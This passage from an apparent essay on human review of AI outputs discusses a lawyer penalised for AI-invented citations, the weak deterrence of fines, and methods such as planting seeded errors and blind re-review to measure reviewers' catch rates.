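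On 5 February 2026, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, so the client lost without a ruling on its arguments. According to Failla, neither court orders nor the threat of sanctions had deterred the lawyer. However, she did not warn him that she was considering a default judgment until after he had filed the last false citation, so the case tests the effect of a general threat of sanctions, not the threat of a sanction this extreme.

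The lawyer said that he had given up an expensive legal database and had no time to use one for free at a library. By his own account, he ran the first brief through three rounds of AI review but did not check the citations himself. Failla did not believe much of his story, so it is poor evidence about his motives. But if he did run those reviews, he responded to the difficulty of checking by adding steps that looked like checking. By the third filing, he can't have thought that detection was unlikely, because he knew that the judge was scrutinising his citations and the other defendant's lawyer had already caught the first errors.

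The heaviest penalty, the default judgment, also fell on the client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says that the client's remedy would presumably be to sue the lawyer for malpractice. Until it sues and wins, the client bears much of the damage instead of the lawyer.

Other courts have punished the lawyers directly. The Straits Times reports that a Mississippi judge fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her court for two years. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from a case after three filings with false citations and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The Louisiana judge who combined a $1,000 fine with a three-hour course addressed both motive and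 knowledge. Even if that lawyer never files an invented quotation again, no one will be able to tell whether the fine, the course or the embarrassment was responsible.

Like the earlier court cases, these leave out the lawyers who took the threat seriously, so they can't show how well sanctions deter. But even a large fine may do little. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes *LeTennier*, a case in which the lawyer was fined $5,000 for invented citations. Suppose that an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of containing an invented case, and that somebody notices one invented case in five. The expected fine for skipping the check is then $50. If checking takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300, the fine alone doesn't make it worthwhile. Even if every invented case were noticed, the expected fine would be only $250.

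Experience can make the threat seem weaker still. With those figures, a lawyer who files 50 unchecked briefs has a 60% chance of never being caught. The longer she goes without being caught, the more reason she has to think her method works. More frequent detection changes this and also gives her information about her errors, which a larger fine doesn't. Reputation and conscience matter too, probably more than money for many lawyers. But Charlotin told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

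### How to plant errors in a review queue

An employer who wants to reward careful reviewers or correct careless ones has to measure care, and average accuracy is a poor measure because it can hide serious lapses. In an experiment by Skitka, students with an automated aid responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without one. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

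Seeded errors measure how often a reviewer catches the AI's mistakes. An employer could use them as follows:

1. Someone takes outputs known to be right and puts mistakes into them, preferably copies of real errors that escaped in the past.
2. The software mixes these outputs into the ordinary queue and makes sure that none of them can go into use.
3. The employer divides the number the reviewer catches by the number planted. If she catches 40 of 50, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. With eight out of ten, the interval would run from 49% to 94%.
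4. The employer uses the catch rate to estimate how many real errors she missed. If she also rejected 40 real errors, there were probably about 50, of which ten escaped.
5. After each decision on a seeded output, the software tells her that it contained a planted error and where it was.

The fourth step works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier to find, the employer will overestimate her catch rate and underestimate how many real errors she missed.

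Lijo used planted errors to measure how checking effort affects an AI reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer caught none of the wrong figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each percentage is based on 25 drafts. An employer could run the same test on human reviewers, varying the time they have for each output, to find out how much a higher quota lowers their catch rate.

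Airports have used this method for many years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray scan of a real bag, then tells the screener that the threat was artificial. This lets airports measure how well screeners detect something they almost never meet in real luggage, and gives screeners feedback they can't get from ordinary bags. It is good evidence that seeding is practical on a large scale, but weaker evidence that seeding improves detection, because an airport with no projected threats has very few real ones for comparison. The laboratory searches by Wolfe's group are more direct evidence, since bursts of common targets reduced misses there but raised false alarms.

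### What seeding costs

Seeding also makes errors more common in the queue, which can lead reviewers to check too much. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the employer adds 40 seeded ones, raising the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 4.8%. With Lijo's values of five minutes to find an error and 600 minutes lost to a missed one, a reviewer who treated planted and real errors alike would spend 8.7 minutes checking each output instead of 50 seconds. Real missed errors would fall from 8.5 to 1.8, but the extra checking would take about 137 hours and save only about 66. It would be worthwhile only if each missed error lost the organisation more than about 20 hours. That could be the case if the reviewer had been ignoring most of the harm to others.

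Reviewers may also warn one another about the planted errors or learn to recognise them, for example because they all come from the same template. If their pay depends only on how many planted errors they catch, they can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The test therefore also has to include outputs known to be correct, so that the employer can count false corrections.

Seeding can also damage trust. A reviewer who discovers that her employer has been secretly testing her may see the programme as a trap, particularly if she loses her bonus over a planted mistake. Telling staff about the seeding in advance should help, as should using the early results for feedback instead of punishment. In medicine or prescribing, the employer has to be certain that a seeded output can't reach a patient.

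### Re-reviewing real outputs blind

Blind re-review can measure reviewers' accuracy without planted errors. The employer takes a random sample of outputs that reviewers have already accepted or rejected and gives them in their original form to a second reviewer, who doesn't know what the first decided. If the two disagree, a third person decides. The accepted outputs show how many errors the first reviewers missed, and the rejected ones show how many outputs they rejected wrongly. The method can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

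Auditing accepted outputs requires large samples when errors are rare. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, the employer would need a sample of about 1,500. The second reviewer also misses errors, and if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error, they will agree on a wrong output. A small audit programme may therefore be more useful for making reviewers expect questions about their decisions than for measuring the error rate precisely.

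### When reviewers become too cautious

Stronger incentives can make review worse if they punish only one kind of mistake. Suppose the harm from a false correction is equivalent to losing 10 minutes, and the harm from a missed error to losing 90. It then makes sense to reject an output if the chance that it is wrong is above 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If the employer adds a personal penalty equivalent to 400 minutes for a missed error, the reviewer's own threshold falls to 10/500, or 2%. She will now reject an output that she thinks is 97% likely to be right, or pass it to a colleague, and her employer will lose much of the benefit of using AI.

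The general bonus in Holstein's experiment also encouraged people to do the work themselves when the AI was better at it. Their accuracy on those images did not fall, but this may be because so many of them copied the AI's label. Reviewers who want to show they contributed might instead change correct outputs.

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) warns that people who work with very capable systems may intervene more than they should, and that managers may blame them for bad outcomes even when they were right to trust the system. A reviewer who expects such blame has good reason to protect herself by rejecting more outputs. Audit results could help defend her, because they would show whether she catches as many errors as her colleagues, even if she missed the one that did the damage.
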